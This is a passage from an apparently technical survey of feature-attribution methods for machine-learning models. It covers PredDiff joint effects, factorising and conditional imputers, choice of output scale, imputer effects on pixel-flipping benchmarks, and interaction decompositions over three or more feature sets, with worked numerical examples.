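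*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that the effects of interactions and dependencies can cancel exactly. It compares two targets, using the share of variance explained instead of information. The first target is the sum of two independent features. The second is the sum of two features with a correlation of 0.5, plus √6 times their product. In both cases, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it. A measure of this kind can therefore be zero even when the features interact strongly.

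Blücher and colleagues ask whether we could avoid the problem by using only data where Y and Z are independent given x, so that the local mutual information is zero. They note that the simplest way for a non-interacting classifier to meet this condition is for Y or Z to carry no information about the class. We must therefore either calculate the local mutual information, which is difficult in practice, or break the dependence between the features, which means running the model on unrealistic inputs. They call this choice the local mutual information dilemma.

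With two classes, features that are independent within each class can also be independent overall only if at least one of them is uninformative. In the clinic, the gap between 16% and 10.24% equals 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, where 0.2 and 0.8 are the proportions of patients with and without the disease, and each 0.6 is the difference between a test's positive rates in the two groups. The gap is zero only if one of those differences is zero. With more than two classes, both features can be informative. Suppose a model classifies pictures as red circles, red squares, blue circles or blue squares, and all four are equally common. Colour and shape are then independent both within each class and overall, and each helps to identify the class.

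### The factorising imputer

Blücher and colleagues choose to break the dependence. A factorising imputer draws the replacements for Y and Z independently of each other, given x:

q(Y, Z|x) = q(Y|x) q(Z|x)

We can build a factorising imputer from any imputer that generates Y and Z together. We draw two samples, (y₁, z₁) and (y₂, z₂), and swap their parts to get (y₁, z₂) and (y₂, z₁). Since the two samples are independent, so are the parts of each new pair. For example, if Y is age, Z is occupation, and the samples are a 20-year-old student and a 70-year-old pensioner, the swap produces a 20-year-old pensioner and a 70-year-old student. The swapped pairs replace both sets in the joint removal. For each main effect, we use only the replacement for the set we remove.

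According to the paper, the swap produces somewhat unrealistic inputs and adds sampling error, though the error is minor compared with the imputer's own inaccuracy. But the paper claims that the swap also makes both leftover terms vanish. If y and z are independent given x, the ratio inside the local mutual information is 1. The distribution of Y is also the same whether or not we know z, so A is 1, and by the same argument B is 1.

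This would be correct if all the probabilities in the two terms came from the imputer, but some of them come from the classifier. The denominator p(y, z|x) is part of the function f. It reflects how often y and z occurred together in the data, and replacing the imputer does not change it. For example, the classifier gives the same probability to a patient with two positive tests whichever imputer we use.

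### Testing the claim

The claim does hold for one kind of classifier. Suppose the class score is a product, f(x, y, z) = g(x, y) h(x, z). Removing Y replaces g with its average, and removing Z replaces h with its average. With a factorising imputer, removing both replaces each factor with its average, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The numerator and denominator of the joint effect then contain the same factors, so the joint effect is log₂ 1 = 0. This proof needs the factorising imputer because, if the replacements were correlated, the average of the product would usually differ from the product of the averages. The proof for numerical outputs does not need this condition.

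The paper gives no numerical example for non-interacting classifiers, so we use the clinic to check whether correct class probabilities have this product form. The two results are the only features, and the classifier gives the true probability of disease for each pair.

| | Second test positive | Second test negative |
|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First test negative | 0.2 | 0.015 |

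If these probabilities were a product, a negative first test would divide the probability by the same factor in both columns. In the left column it divides 0.8 by 4, so the lower right cell would have to be 0.2/4 = 0.05. The true value is 1/65, or about 0.015, so these probabilities are not a product.

The factorising imputer makes each test positive with probability 0.32, independently of the other. For a patient with two positive results, we get:

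prediction without one test = 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.392

prediction without both = 0.1024 × 0.8 + 0.4352 × 0.2 + 0.4624 × 0.0154 = 0.176

joint effect = log₂ [(0.392 × 0.392) / (0.8 × 0.176)] = 0.13 bits

The joint effect is not zero, so the claim is false in general. The factorising imputer does slightly worse here than the ordinary joint imputer, which gave −0.06 bits. The whole discrepancy comes from the lower right cell. If we put 0.05 there instead, the prediction without both tests becomes 0.192 and the joint effect is exactly zero.

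The joint effect arises because the swap also creates a dependence within the class. Suppose we pair each patient's first result with another patient's second result, and that the classifier's probabilities are correct for this new population. The two results are now independent among all patients but dependent among patients with the disease, which the definition of a non-interacting classifier rules out. Of the patients with the disease, 71.2% test positive on the first test and 71.2% on the second, so independence would put 50.8% of them in the double-positive group. The actual share is 46.5%, and log₂(0.508/0.465) gives the joint effect of 0.13 bits.

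In *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets*, Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2017) shuffle feature values only among examples of the same class, retrain the classifier on the shuffled data, and check whether it becomes less accurate. In the clinic, the tests are already independent within each class, so this shuffling would change nothing except by chance, and the method would correctly find no interaction. Blücher and colleagues also cite this paper's definition of interaction.

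They tried it on 1,000 artificial examples with four features, the first two of which were informative only in combination. With a random forest and with a support vector machine, another standard classifier, the method correctly grouped those two features and left the others separate. With a naive Bayes classifier, which cannot use interactions, every grouping was equally good. But the method describes what a type of classifier can learn from a dataset, so it cannot replace a score for a single prediction. Shuffling within classes would not repair PredDiff either, because in the clinic example the shuffling reproduces the true joint distribution, for which the joint effect is −0.06 bits.

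An error of 0.13 bits might seem tolerable, since removing both tests changes the prediction by 2.18 bits in total. But the same patient also has a probability of 0.2 of being healthy, and we can explain that probability instead. It rises to 0.608 without one test and 0.824 without both, so the joint effect for the class "healthy" is:

log₂ [(0.608 × 0.608) / (0.2 × 0.824)] = 1.17 bits

This is more than half the size of the total change for that class, −2.04 bits. The classifier, patient and tests are unchanged, and the tests are independent evidence for both classes. A large joint effect on this scale therefore does not by itself show that a classifier combines two features.

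No improvement to the classifier can make both joint effects zero for every patient. That would generally require both class probabilities to be products. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1, this is possible only if one of the feature sets has no influence on the prediction.

Blücher and colleagues mention a correction to the joint effect that passes this test. Some models and imputers give exact probabilities for their inputs, which we could use to calculate the two leftover terms and subtract them. In the clinic example, we would keep the ordinary joint imputer and subtract 0.64 and −0.70 from its joint effect of −0.06, which leaves exactly zero. For images or text, the correction requires accurate estimates of how probable each combination of features is, and the swap was meant to avoid making those estimates.

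### Which output scale to use

Blücher and colleagues also use the no-interaction property to choose among output scales. They compare logarithms of probabilities with two common alternatives, raw probabilities and log-odds (log₂[p/(1 − p)]), and conclude that only logarithms of probabilities satisfy the property. We can compare these three scales using the clinic's patient with two positive tests, and add a fourth, which takes the log-odds of each prediction before averaging rather than after.

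| Output scale | Joint effect, factorising imputer | Joint effect, fully conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the average probability | 0.13 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Average probability | −0.19 | 0 |
| Log-odds of the average probability | −1.04 bits | 0 bits |
| Average log-odds | 0 bits | 1.44 bits |

With the factorising imputer, none of the paper's three scales gives zero. The logarithmic effect is 0.13 bits for disease and 1.17 bits for health, and the effect on the log-odds of the average probability is the difference between them, −1.04 bits. The logarithm therefore comes closer to zero than the log-odds when we explain the class "disease", but the log-odds come slightly closer when we explain "healthy". We can't rank the raw probability against these two, because its effect of −0.19 is a change in probability and not a number of bits.

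With fully conditional removal, the logarithm is the only one of the three that gives a nonzero joint effect. The zero for raw probabilities is a coincidence, and would become 0.16 if half of the clinic's patients had the disease. The zero for log-odds holds for any non-interacting classifier with two classes and correct probabilities. The odds are the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other, and their shared denominator, p(y, z|x), cancels. Each positive test then adds 2 bits to the log-odds, which go from −2 to 0 to 2.

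Averaging the log-odds relies on the same cancellation but requires less of the imputer. The log-odds of a non-interacting two-class classifier are a sum of a term for Y and a term for Z, so the earlier proof for numerical outputs applies. The joint effect is exactly zero as long as all the replacements come from the same distribution, whether or not it factorises. In the clinic, the average log-odds are −0.72 without one test and −3.44 without both. Each main effect is 2.72 bits, and the two add up to the full difference of 5.44 bits. Temperature scaling preserves this result because, with two classes, it only divides all the log-odds by the same number.

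On the paper's own scale, the no-interaction property still fails if logarithms are taken before averaging instead of after. With the factorising imputer, the joint effect is then 0.79 bits, which is worse than 0.13. The failure comes from the denominator of the probabilities, which cancels only when classes are compared with each other.

Blücher and colleagues have another argument for logarithms, from Shapley values. For two features that do not interact, they want the Shapley value of one feature not to depend on what the other says about the class. With raw probabilities it does depend on it. With logarithms of probabilities, the other feature's class probability cancels, and what remains is:

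Shapley value of Y = log₂ p(c|y) − log₂ p(c) + ½ log₂ [p(y) p(z) / p(y, z)]

The last term, which again comes from the correlation between the features, is −0.32 bits in the clinic example and reduces the value of a positive test from 1.32 bits to 1 bit. They call this term inevitable. With log-odds it disappears, and each test's value is exactly the 2 bits of evidence it contributes. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer logarithms to raw probabilities, and an even better one to use log-odds.

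The case for logarithms is weaker than the paper claims, because the no-interaction property is not unique to them. Logarithms do suit scores that are products, and they give the relevance of a single feature set a clear meaning as information about the class. But I think average log-odds are the better default for detecting interactions between two feature sets in a two-class model.

Average log-odds also have drawbacks. Blücher and colleagues object to a related alternative because it breaks the connection with the probability that remains after removal, and the same objection applies here. Average log-odds of −3.44 correspond to a probability of about 0.08, but a doctor who knew neither test result would correctly say 0.2. Log-odds are also unbounded, so a few replacements for which the model is almost certain can dominate the average.

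With more than two classes, the odds between any two particular classes still split into separate terms, because the shared denominator cancels. The odds of one class against all the others together generally do not, because the others form a mixture, and features that are independent within each class can be correlated in the mixture. For a bird classifier, we would therefore compare "heron" with "crane", and the joint effect of two image regions may change if we compare "heron" with "stork" instead.

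## How the replacement values change the measured effects

The taxi and clinic examples came with known probabilities. For a photograph or a patient record we have to choose an imputer, and different imputers can give different joint effects for the same model and the same input. A product is the simplest case. If the model contains the term cYZ, each pair of replacement values contributes c(y − Y)(z − Z) to the shielded joint effect, so the average is:

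shielded joint effect = c × [(y − mean of Y)(z − mean of Z) + covariance of Y and Z]

The means and the covariance are those of the replacement values. The covariance is positive when Y and Z tend to be high together. The table shows the results of five imputers for the term 4YZ at y = 1, z = 2.

| Replacement values | Shielded joint effect |
|---|---|
| Always Y = 0 and Z = 0 | 8 |
| Independent draws, both averaging 0 | 8 |
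| Correlated draws, both averaging 0, with covariance 0.7 | 10.8 |
| Independent draws averaging 0.5 and 1, because the remaining features predict values near the observed ones | 2 |
| Always Y = 1 and Z = 0 | 0 |

The last imputer fails to remove Y because it replaces Y with the value Y already had. The others remove both features, but they compare the input with different alternatives.

### Constant and blurred patches

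The imputer that needs the least computation replaces removed features with one fixed value, such as black, grey or the average colour of the dataset. This value does not depend on the remaining features, and the imputer factorises trivially because there is only one possible replacement.

A network trained on ordinary photographs may respond to a grey square as if it were part of the scene. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the resulting distortion missingness bias. We can measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with randomly removed features. The bias is especially problematic for joint effects, because two grey squares may together trigger a class that neither triggers alone, producing a joint effect that comes from the squares rather than the photograph.

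The outline of the gap can also reveal information. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. If we grey out the object, a classifier retrained on such images can still get the answer from the gap's position. Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, fills the gap with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels plus some noise, which makes the outline harder to detect.

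Blurring the region looks more natural than greying it out, but Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBO* that a blur obscures information without eliminating it. The blurred patch is an average of the original pixels, including those we meant to remove, so a large dark shape is still visible.

A fixed value can also match the observed one by accident, as in the last row of the table. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe pressure recordings from the oesophagus in which the sign of disease is the absence of normal pressure patterns. Replacing a low-pressure region with zeros barely changes the recording, so the region that matters most gets almost no score. Geiger and colleagues instead replace it using a generated healthy version of the same recording. On three medical datasets, this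 gave more faithful attributions than zeros, blurs or noise. Their experiments use integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the input, but an accidental match would affect a joint effect in the same way.

### Values copied from real data

The training-set imputer copies the missing values from randomly chosen training examples. Each copied value is real, but it may not fit the features that remain. The imputer factorises if Y and Z come from separate training examples, which makes them independent, but not if they come from the same example, which preserves their usual relationship. Blücher and colleagues use a separate example for each image segment. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a more extreme version that draws every feature separately, which also breaks the relationships between features within Y. This makes the inputs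 even less realistic, yet the analysts in its study rated this version the clearest.

The Mahalanobis imputer also copies training values, but it gives more weight to examples whose remaining features resemble the input's. It measures resemblance with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for each feature's spread and the correlations between features. With dozens of remaining features, few examples are close on all of them, so the average either depends on a few examples or includes poor matches. Blücher and colleagues call this imputer conditional. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark of Shapley explanations for data that vary over space and time, classifies a similar imputer as off-manifold. Both labels are defensible, since the imputer weights examples by similarity but still copies one example's values into another.

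For images, the colour-histogram imputer draws a colour from those present in the photograph and fills the whole patch with it. It ignores where the colours appear, so a missing patch of sky may be filled with green. The imputer factorises if it draws a colour separately for each patch.

### Generated values

A conditional Gaussian imputer assumes that the features jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, which gives an exact formula for the distribution of the missing features given the remaining ones. If Y and a remaining feature X both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r, the replacements for Y have mean rx and variance 1 − r², where x is the value of X. The method needs no training beyond estimating means and covariances. But it can only represent linear relationships, and it may fill a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 with a value like 0.4.

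A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short random code and reconstructs the input from it. Blücher and colleagues use one to replace removed features. They fill the gap with provisional values, pass the whole input through the network, restore the observed values, and repeat, so the values in the gap gradually come to fit their surroundings. Blücher and colleagues found these replacements more realistic than patches from the training set, but less diverse.

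Inpainting models fill in missing parts of an image. Simple ones extend the surrounding pixels into the gap, while diffusion models start from noise and remove it step by step. Afshar and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on healthy lymph-node tissue, so that it replaces a tumour with normal tissue. They used it to test explanation methods for a cancer classifier, and report that the test's precision in predicting the methods' performance rose from 42% to 71%. A general-purpose inpainting model may instead restore what we removed. For example, if we remove a heron's head but leave the rest of the bird visible, a heron's head is the most realistic way to fill the gap.

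For text, a masked language model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability for each gap in a sentence. If we hide two words and fill both gaps from a single pass, the draws are independent, so the imputer factorises without any swapping, but it may produce pairs such as "Los Francisco". Filling the gaps one after the other avoids such pairs but makes the draws dependent. When Y and Z are phrases, we can combine the two approaches by filling each phrase word by word while the other phrase stays hidden.

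| Imputer | Uses the remaining features | Factorises across Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | No | Yes |
| Blur | Yes, and the removed ones | Yes, as there is only one replacement |
| Training set | No | With separate examples for Y and Z |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | After swapping |
| Colour histogram | Only the image's colours | With separate draws for Y and Z |
| Conditional Gaussian | Yes | After swapping, or if Y and Z are uncorrelated given x |
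| Variational autoencoder | Yes | After swapping |
| Diffusion inpainting | Yes | After swapping |
| Masked language model | Yes | If one pass fills both gaps |

Sometimes missing inputs have already been filled in before the explanation begins. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, spinal-fluid tests and other data, some of which are often unavailable. Kamalov hid up to four kinds of test for 307 people with complete records and filled the gaps in five ways. The hidden tests still received 12% to 23% of the total attribution, and 28% to 45% when all four were missing. A joint effect between a real blood test and a missing scan would likewise reflect the filled-in value, so such inputs should not serve as Y or Z.

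### Marginal or conditional replacement

Researchers have disagreed about whether to use marginal or conditional imputers, mostly in work on Shapley values. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes this as a choice between explanations true to the model and explanations true to the data.

The argument for marginal replacement is that changing one input while holding the others fixed shows how a model works, even if the resulting combination does not occur in real data. A conditional imputer chooses replacements that depend on the other features, so the score can reflect a relationship in the data that the model does not use. This matters particularly for interactions, because when features are correlated, conditional removal can produce interaction terms even for an additive model, as Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP*. They call these terms redundant, as opposed to synergistic, and prove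 that Shapley values cannot distinguish the two. They still prefer conditional removal, because they think marginal replacement puts too much weight on the model's formula and too little on the statistics of the data.

The best argument for conditional replacement is that marginal scores can depend entirely on predictions there is no reason to trust. Suppose again that y and z are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and that the model correctly predicts 0 for (0, 0) and 2 for (1, 1). Let u and v be its predictions for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. With independent replacements, the shielded joint effect at (1, 1) is 0.5 − (u + v)/4. It is 0.5 if u and v are both 0, zero if they are both 1, and −0.5 if they are both 2. Training did not determine u and v, so the measured interaction depends on how the model happens to extrapolate. Sarpong and Commey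 make the same point about off-manifold inputs in general.

Unrealistic inputs also allow deliberate deception, as Blücher and colleagues note. A lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but gives harmless answers for impossible combinations of age, income and address. Marginal replacement would mostly test the model on those impossible combinations, so it could miss the discrimination.

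Conditional replacement also has a practical weakness, because the conditional distribution has to be estimated. Oh compared conditional and marginal replacement on the function x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, with a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and x₃. The conditional replacements were drawn from similar training examples. Conditional replacement always gave the highest score to the true pair, x₃ and x₄, when Oh explained the function itself. For models fitted to noisy data, it ranked that pair first in only 79% of cases with a random forest and 84% with boosted trees, and marginal replacement did better. The leftover terms from the data's dependence cannot explain this difference, because Oh used the same replacement pairs in all four terms. The conditional replacements were probably closer to the observed values, which shrank the true interaction relative to the fitted models' errors.

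On six real datasets, the choice of replacement values changed Oh's importance rankings moderately. Agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.47 for Californian house prices to 0.82 for insurance charges, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The share of the effects that came from interactions changed by at most 0.07.

Blücher and colleagues also tried both Mahalanobis and training-set replacements on a random forest that predicts mortality from 79 features in a health survey of 14,407 people. With both, the strongest interaction was between age and blood pressure, followed by age and sex. Only the third and fourth pairs swapped ranks. The strongest interactions may therefore stay the same when the imputer changes, at least in tabular data, although one dataset is not enough to establish this.

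The two-set decomposition takes something from both sides of the dispute. Its imputer can condition on X, but does not condition on z when replacing Y to measure a main effect. This seems the right compromise for detecting interactions, because some unusual pairs of Y and Z are unavoidable, but their values need not be implausible given the rest of the input. If Y and Z are nearly copies of each other, we should treat the joint effect as a description of how the model extrapolates.

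### What happens to nearly identical features

Blücher and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on four Gaussian features, A to D, with the function:

f = A² + 3B + sin(πC) − D³/2 + 2 × (sign of A) × |B|

Only A and B interact. The features had variance 1 and a correlation of 0.7, and the test explained the function itself instead of a trained model, so training errors could not affect the result. PredDiff's scores for C still followed the sine curve, and the joint effect of A and B kept its shape, although some effects were smaller than with independent features. The Shapley values for C and D were tilted, because a high C makes a high B likely, so part of the effect of 3B is attributed to C. Correlation also obscured the interaction between A and B in the Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to pairs.

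When features are perfectly correlated, the imputer recovers each one from its copy, as in the earlier example with two equal features. Each PredDiff relevance is therefore zero, whereas Shapley values divide the credit evenly. This result comes from an argument rather than an experiment.

The table gives the scores of two features, Y and Z, which each have mean 0 and variance 1 and have correlation r. It covers one model that adds the features and another that uses only Y, both at y = z = 1 with a conditional imputer.

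| Model | Method | r = 0 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y + Z | PredDiff relevance | 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| Y + Z | Shapley value | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2Y | PredDiff relevance | 2, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2Y | Shapley value | 2, 0 | 1.3, 0.7 | 1, 1 |

At r = 0.7, the Shapley value gives 0.7 to Z in a model that never uses Z. This is reasonable if we want to know which features carry information about the prediction, but it would mislead an engineer looking for the features the model relies on. PredDiff gives Z a score of zero at every correlation, but its scores for the features the model uses shrink as the correlation rises.

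A high PredDiff relevance indicates that the model responds to something in the feature that the other features do not supply. If the relevance is near zero, the next step is to remove the feature together with its likely duplicates. In this example, removing them together gives a relevance of 2 for both models at every correlation. A high Shapley value indicates only that the feature, or something correlated with it, matters to the prediction.

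At r = 1, the two models make identical predictions on all the data, and neither method distinguishes them. The main effects of the two-set decomposition do, because they ignore the other feature's value. These effects stay at 1 and 1 for Y + Z and at 2 and 0 for 2Y, and the joint effect is zero for both models. However, computing them requires pairs of feature values that never occur in the data.

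Trained models may be closer to 2Y than to Y + Z. Oh found that models given a feature and a near-copy relied mainly on one of them, and that the copy had no relevant effect in 72% of the explanations of a boosted-tree model. Retraining a model may change which feature it relies on more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that a conditional imputer does not remove this instability when the two features' true effects are equal or nearly so. The paper's experiment is weaker evidence than its theorem because the experiment compares two settings of one software package rather than two carefully built imputers.

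### Rankings of explanation methods

Researchers often compare explanation methods by pixel flipping. They remove image regions in the order of importance a method assigns and record the probability of the original class after each step. With a good explanation, the probability should fall quickly when the most influential regions are removed first and stay high for as long as possible when the least influential are removed first. Pixel flipping also needs an imputer, so the choice of imputer affects the test as well as the explanations.

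Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the replacement values change the measured effects. They tested 40 set-ups on 100 photographs, combining five imputers, two image classifiers and four numbers of regions, from 25 to 5,000. The imputers filled in removed regions using the average colour, training-set patches, the colour histogram, a simple inpainting algorithm or a diffusion model.

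The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods when the most influential regions were removed first, and 23 when the least influential were. In one comparison of three methods with the most influential regions removed first, integrated gradients ranked best with training-set patches as replacements and worst with diffusion inpainting. Anyone who wanted to promote a particular method could have looked for a set-up that favoured it.

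Blücher and colleagues removed regions at random and averaged the probability the classifier still assigned to the original class. They call this average the R-OMS score and treat a high value as a sign that the altered images are reliable. The imputer, which fills in the removed regions, affected the score more than the classifier or the number and shape of the regions did. Diffusion inpainting scored highest. Training-set patches scored low even though they came from real photographs, because their content did not fit the rest of the image.

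The same grey patches also had different effects on two classifiers with the same architecture. One lost confidence quickly, while the other, which had more elaborate training, still recognised heavily covered images. We therefore can't judge an imputer just by looking at the images it produces.

One weakness of the R-OMS score is that an imputer can preserve the original class by painting the removed object back. In its favour, diffusion inpainting gave results close to those of leaving the patches out. A vision transformer allows patches to be left out because it processes an image as a list of patches.

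Their remedy for the conflicting rankings uses both removal orders. Suppose that random removal leaves an average probability of R. Removing the most influential regions first can improve on this by at most R, since the probability cannot fall below 0, and removing the least influential first can improve on it by at most 1 − R. An imputer that quickly destroys the prediction therefore leaves little room for differences in the first test, and a gentle one leaves little room in the second. The symmetric relevance gain adds the two improvements:

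symmetric relevance gain = average probability, least influential first − average probability, most influential first

R cancels, and the highest possible score is 1 for every imputer. With this measure, the 40 set-ups gave 7 different rankings instead of 17 or 23, and the remaining disagreements involved only neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

In a final comparison with 25 regions and the simple inpainting algorithm, Shapley values scored 0.47 and PredDiff 0.33. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the prediction back through the network, scored 0.35. Shapley values did best when they used the same imputer as the test, but still scored 0.40 with the worst mismatch. PredDiff's lower score is unsurprising because pixel flipping removes many regions in succession, while PredDiff scores each region by removing it alone.

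The symmetric measure makes the comparison of methods more consistent, but it does not identify the correct imputer for an explanation, and it ranks only scores for single features. In 2022, Blücher and colleagues proposed a systematic study of how the imputer affects joint effects on a large image dataset. None of the 40 set-ups measured a joint effect, so they do not replace that study.

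## Three or more feature sets, and other measures of interaction

The two-set decomposition holds every feature outside Y and Z at its observed value, so it can't show whether a third feature changes how Y and Z interact. In a model of mortality, for example, age and blood pressure might interact differently in men and women. Blücher and colleagues therefore extend the decomposition to any number of feature sets. Game theorists and statisticians developed closely related decompositions decades earlier, and most other measures of interaction build on those.

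### Seven effects for three sets

Let A, B and C be three feature sets, and let all other features keep their observed values, which we leave out of the notation. The anchored expansion now has eight terms: a constant, one term for each set, one for each pair, and one for all three together. The last is an alternating sum of eight predictions:

ABC term = f(A, B, C) − f(A, B, c) − f(A, b, C) − f(a, B, C) + f(A, b, c) + f(a, B, c) + f(a, b, C) − f(a, b, c)

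Like the YZ term in the two-set case, it is zero whenever one of the sets has its observed value.

As before, we score each term by its relevance, which gives three main effects, three pairwise joint effects and one three-way joint effect. We can calculate all seven from the drops in the prediction, where drop(A, B) means the original prediction minus the average prediction without A and B:

main effect of A = drop(A)

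joint effect of A and B = drop(A, B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

joint effect of A, B and C = drop(A, B, C) − drop(A, B) − drop(A, C) − drop(B, C) + drop(A) + drop(B) + drop(C)

The same pattern extends to larger groups. We take the drop for the whole group, subtract the drops for all subgroups that lack one member, add the drops for those that lack two, and keep alternating signs.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* uses the function f = A + B + C + AB + ABC as an example, where the three features are independent and each average zero. At a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, the prediction is 14.

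| Removed | Nothing | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop | 0 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

The main effects are 9, 10 and 9. The joint effects are −8 for A and B, −6 for A and C, and −6 for B and C. The three-way effect is 14 − 11 − 12 − 13 + 9 + 10 + 9 = 6. The seven effects add up to 14.

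The three-way effect measures how much the joint effect of two sets changes when the third is also removed. The joint effect of A and B is −8 when C is observed and −2 when C is removed, a difference of 6. Starting with a different pair gives the same difference. In the earlier example, the OR of three inputs that are all 1, every main and pairwise effect is zero, so the three-way effect is the entire drop of 1/8.

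With N sets, the expansion has a constant and 2^N − 1 effects. The effects always add up to the drop from removing all the sets together, because every smaller drop is added as often as it is subtracted. If the sets cover the whole input, removing them all leaves the model's average prediction, so the effects add up to the prediction minus that average, as Shapley values do. PredDiff's single scores usually don't have this property, and Blücher and colleagues reply that including the interactions restores it.

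In practice, we can't include all the effects. An image divided into 50 regions has about 10^15. Blücher and colleagues consider it an advantage that the calculation can stop at any order. Each effect calculated up to that point is correct, but the running total may be far from the final one. In the example above, the total is 28 after the main effects, 8 after the pairs and 14 at the end. The running total is much further off for a product of ten independent features that each average zero. Each of the 1,023 effects is as large as the product, so the running total is 10 times the product after the main effects, −35 times after the pairs and 85 times after the triples.

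### Building up from an empty input

PredDiff starts with the full input and removes features, but we can also start with an empty input and add them. The economist John Harsanyi took this approach in 1963 for games in which groups of players earn money together. A group's Harsanyi dividend is the amount it earns minus the sum of the dividends of all smaller groups within it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) uses such games to compare explanation methods. The features are the players, and a group's earnings are replaced by the average prediction when we know only the features in that group.

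In the three-feature example, the average prediction is 1 if we know only A, 2 if we know only B, and 5 if we know both. The dividend of the pair is therefore 5 − 1 − 2 = 2.

| | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| PredDiff effect (raw) | 9 | 10 | 9 | −8 | −6 | −6 | 6 | 14 |

The dividends are the five terms of the function at this input. The PredDiff joint effect of A and C is −6 because both appear in the product ABC, although no term contains only those two. In general, the PredDiff effect of a group is the sum of the dividends of every group that contains it, with the sign reversed if the group has an even number of members. The main effect of A is 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, and the joint effect of A and B is −(2 + 6) = −8.

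Dividends are simpler for some models and PredDiff effects for others. The product of ten features has a single nonzero dividend but 1,023 PredDiff effects. An OR of ten inputs that are all 1 has one nonzero PredDiff effect but 1,023 dividends, each either 1/1,024 or −1/1,024, if each replacement is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This is because the average prediction drops only when all ten inputs are missing, and then by 1/1,024. Dividends are better suited to combinations that need every part, such as "not bad", and PredDiff to redundancy, as when a classifier could recognise a heron by its head, its neck or its legs.

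Blücher and colleagues also define shielded effects for three sets. They measure each main effect with the other two sets missing, which gives 1, 2 and 3, the same as the dividends. But their formula uses each pair's total contribution with the third set missing (5, 4 and 5) rather than its interaction. Together, these totals count each main effect twice, so the formula subtracts each main effect once (14 − 6 + 6 = 14). The dividends are the better choice for someone who wants three-set interactions comparable to the two-set shielded joint effect.

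### Functional ANOVA

Statisticians apply the same construction to whole functions. Functional ANOVA writes a function as a constant plus one term for every group of features. To find a group's term, we average the function over all features outside the group, then subtract the constant and the terms of all the smaller groups it contains. If the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the function, which is why the method is called analysis of variance. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations* proves that the value of each term at a given input is the group's Harsanyi dividend.

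The paper classifies explanation methods by how they remove features (with a fixed baseline, marginally or conditionally) and by how much of the larger interactions they include. The second criterion extends the earlier distinction between pure and full effects to interactions. For A and B in the example, the pure interaction, without C, is 2, and the full interaction, with C, is 8. Partial interactions, such as the Shapley indices below, lie in between because they average over different sets of known features.

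The paper measured how much of the variance in a model's predictions of Californian house prices came from each feature. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, because it mattered mainly in combination with latitude and longitude.

Correlation makes the pure and full effects diverge for a different reason. Another experiment in the paper used four features with correlations of 0.9, including one that had no influence on the target. With conditional removal, all four had equally high pure effects and small full effects. The pure effects are high because each feature on its own serves as a proxy for the others. This also means that removing one feature loses little information, so the full effects are small, as are PredDiff's scores for nearly identical features.

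The paper classifies PredDiff's joint effect as a full interaction with conditional removal. This is correct except for the sign, since a full interaction of 8 corresponds to a shielded joint effect of 8 but a raw joint effect of −8. However, conditional functional ANOVA replaces Y with values that fit both x and z, whereas PredDiff's joint effect uses values that fit x, whether or not they fit z. As a result, only PredDiff's version is guaranteed to be zero for an additive model when Y and Z are correlated given x.

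Gevaert and Saeys describe each method by the same three choices as Covert and colleagues, and express the last one, how to combine the results, as a set of weights. They list PredDiff as explaining the model's output using conditional removal, although for a classifier it explains the logarithm of the output. For a single feature set, the weights are 1 for the intact input and −1 for the input without the set. For the raw joint effect of Y and Z, they are 1 for the input without Y and for the input without Z, and −1 for the intact input and for the input without both.

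They also prove that every way of splitting a function into additive terms corresponds to some way of removing features, and that every method of this type amounts to scoring a game. For PredDiff's joint effects, each pair of features needs its own game, because the replacements for Y ignore whichever feature Y is paired with. A map of all pairwise joint effects therefore combines results from many games, unless the imputer is marginal.

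### Scores for logical queries

A sentence of 20 words has more than a million dividends, so we need a way to summarise them. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, add up the dividends of all groups that satisfy a logical query, such as "not AND bad".

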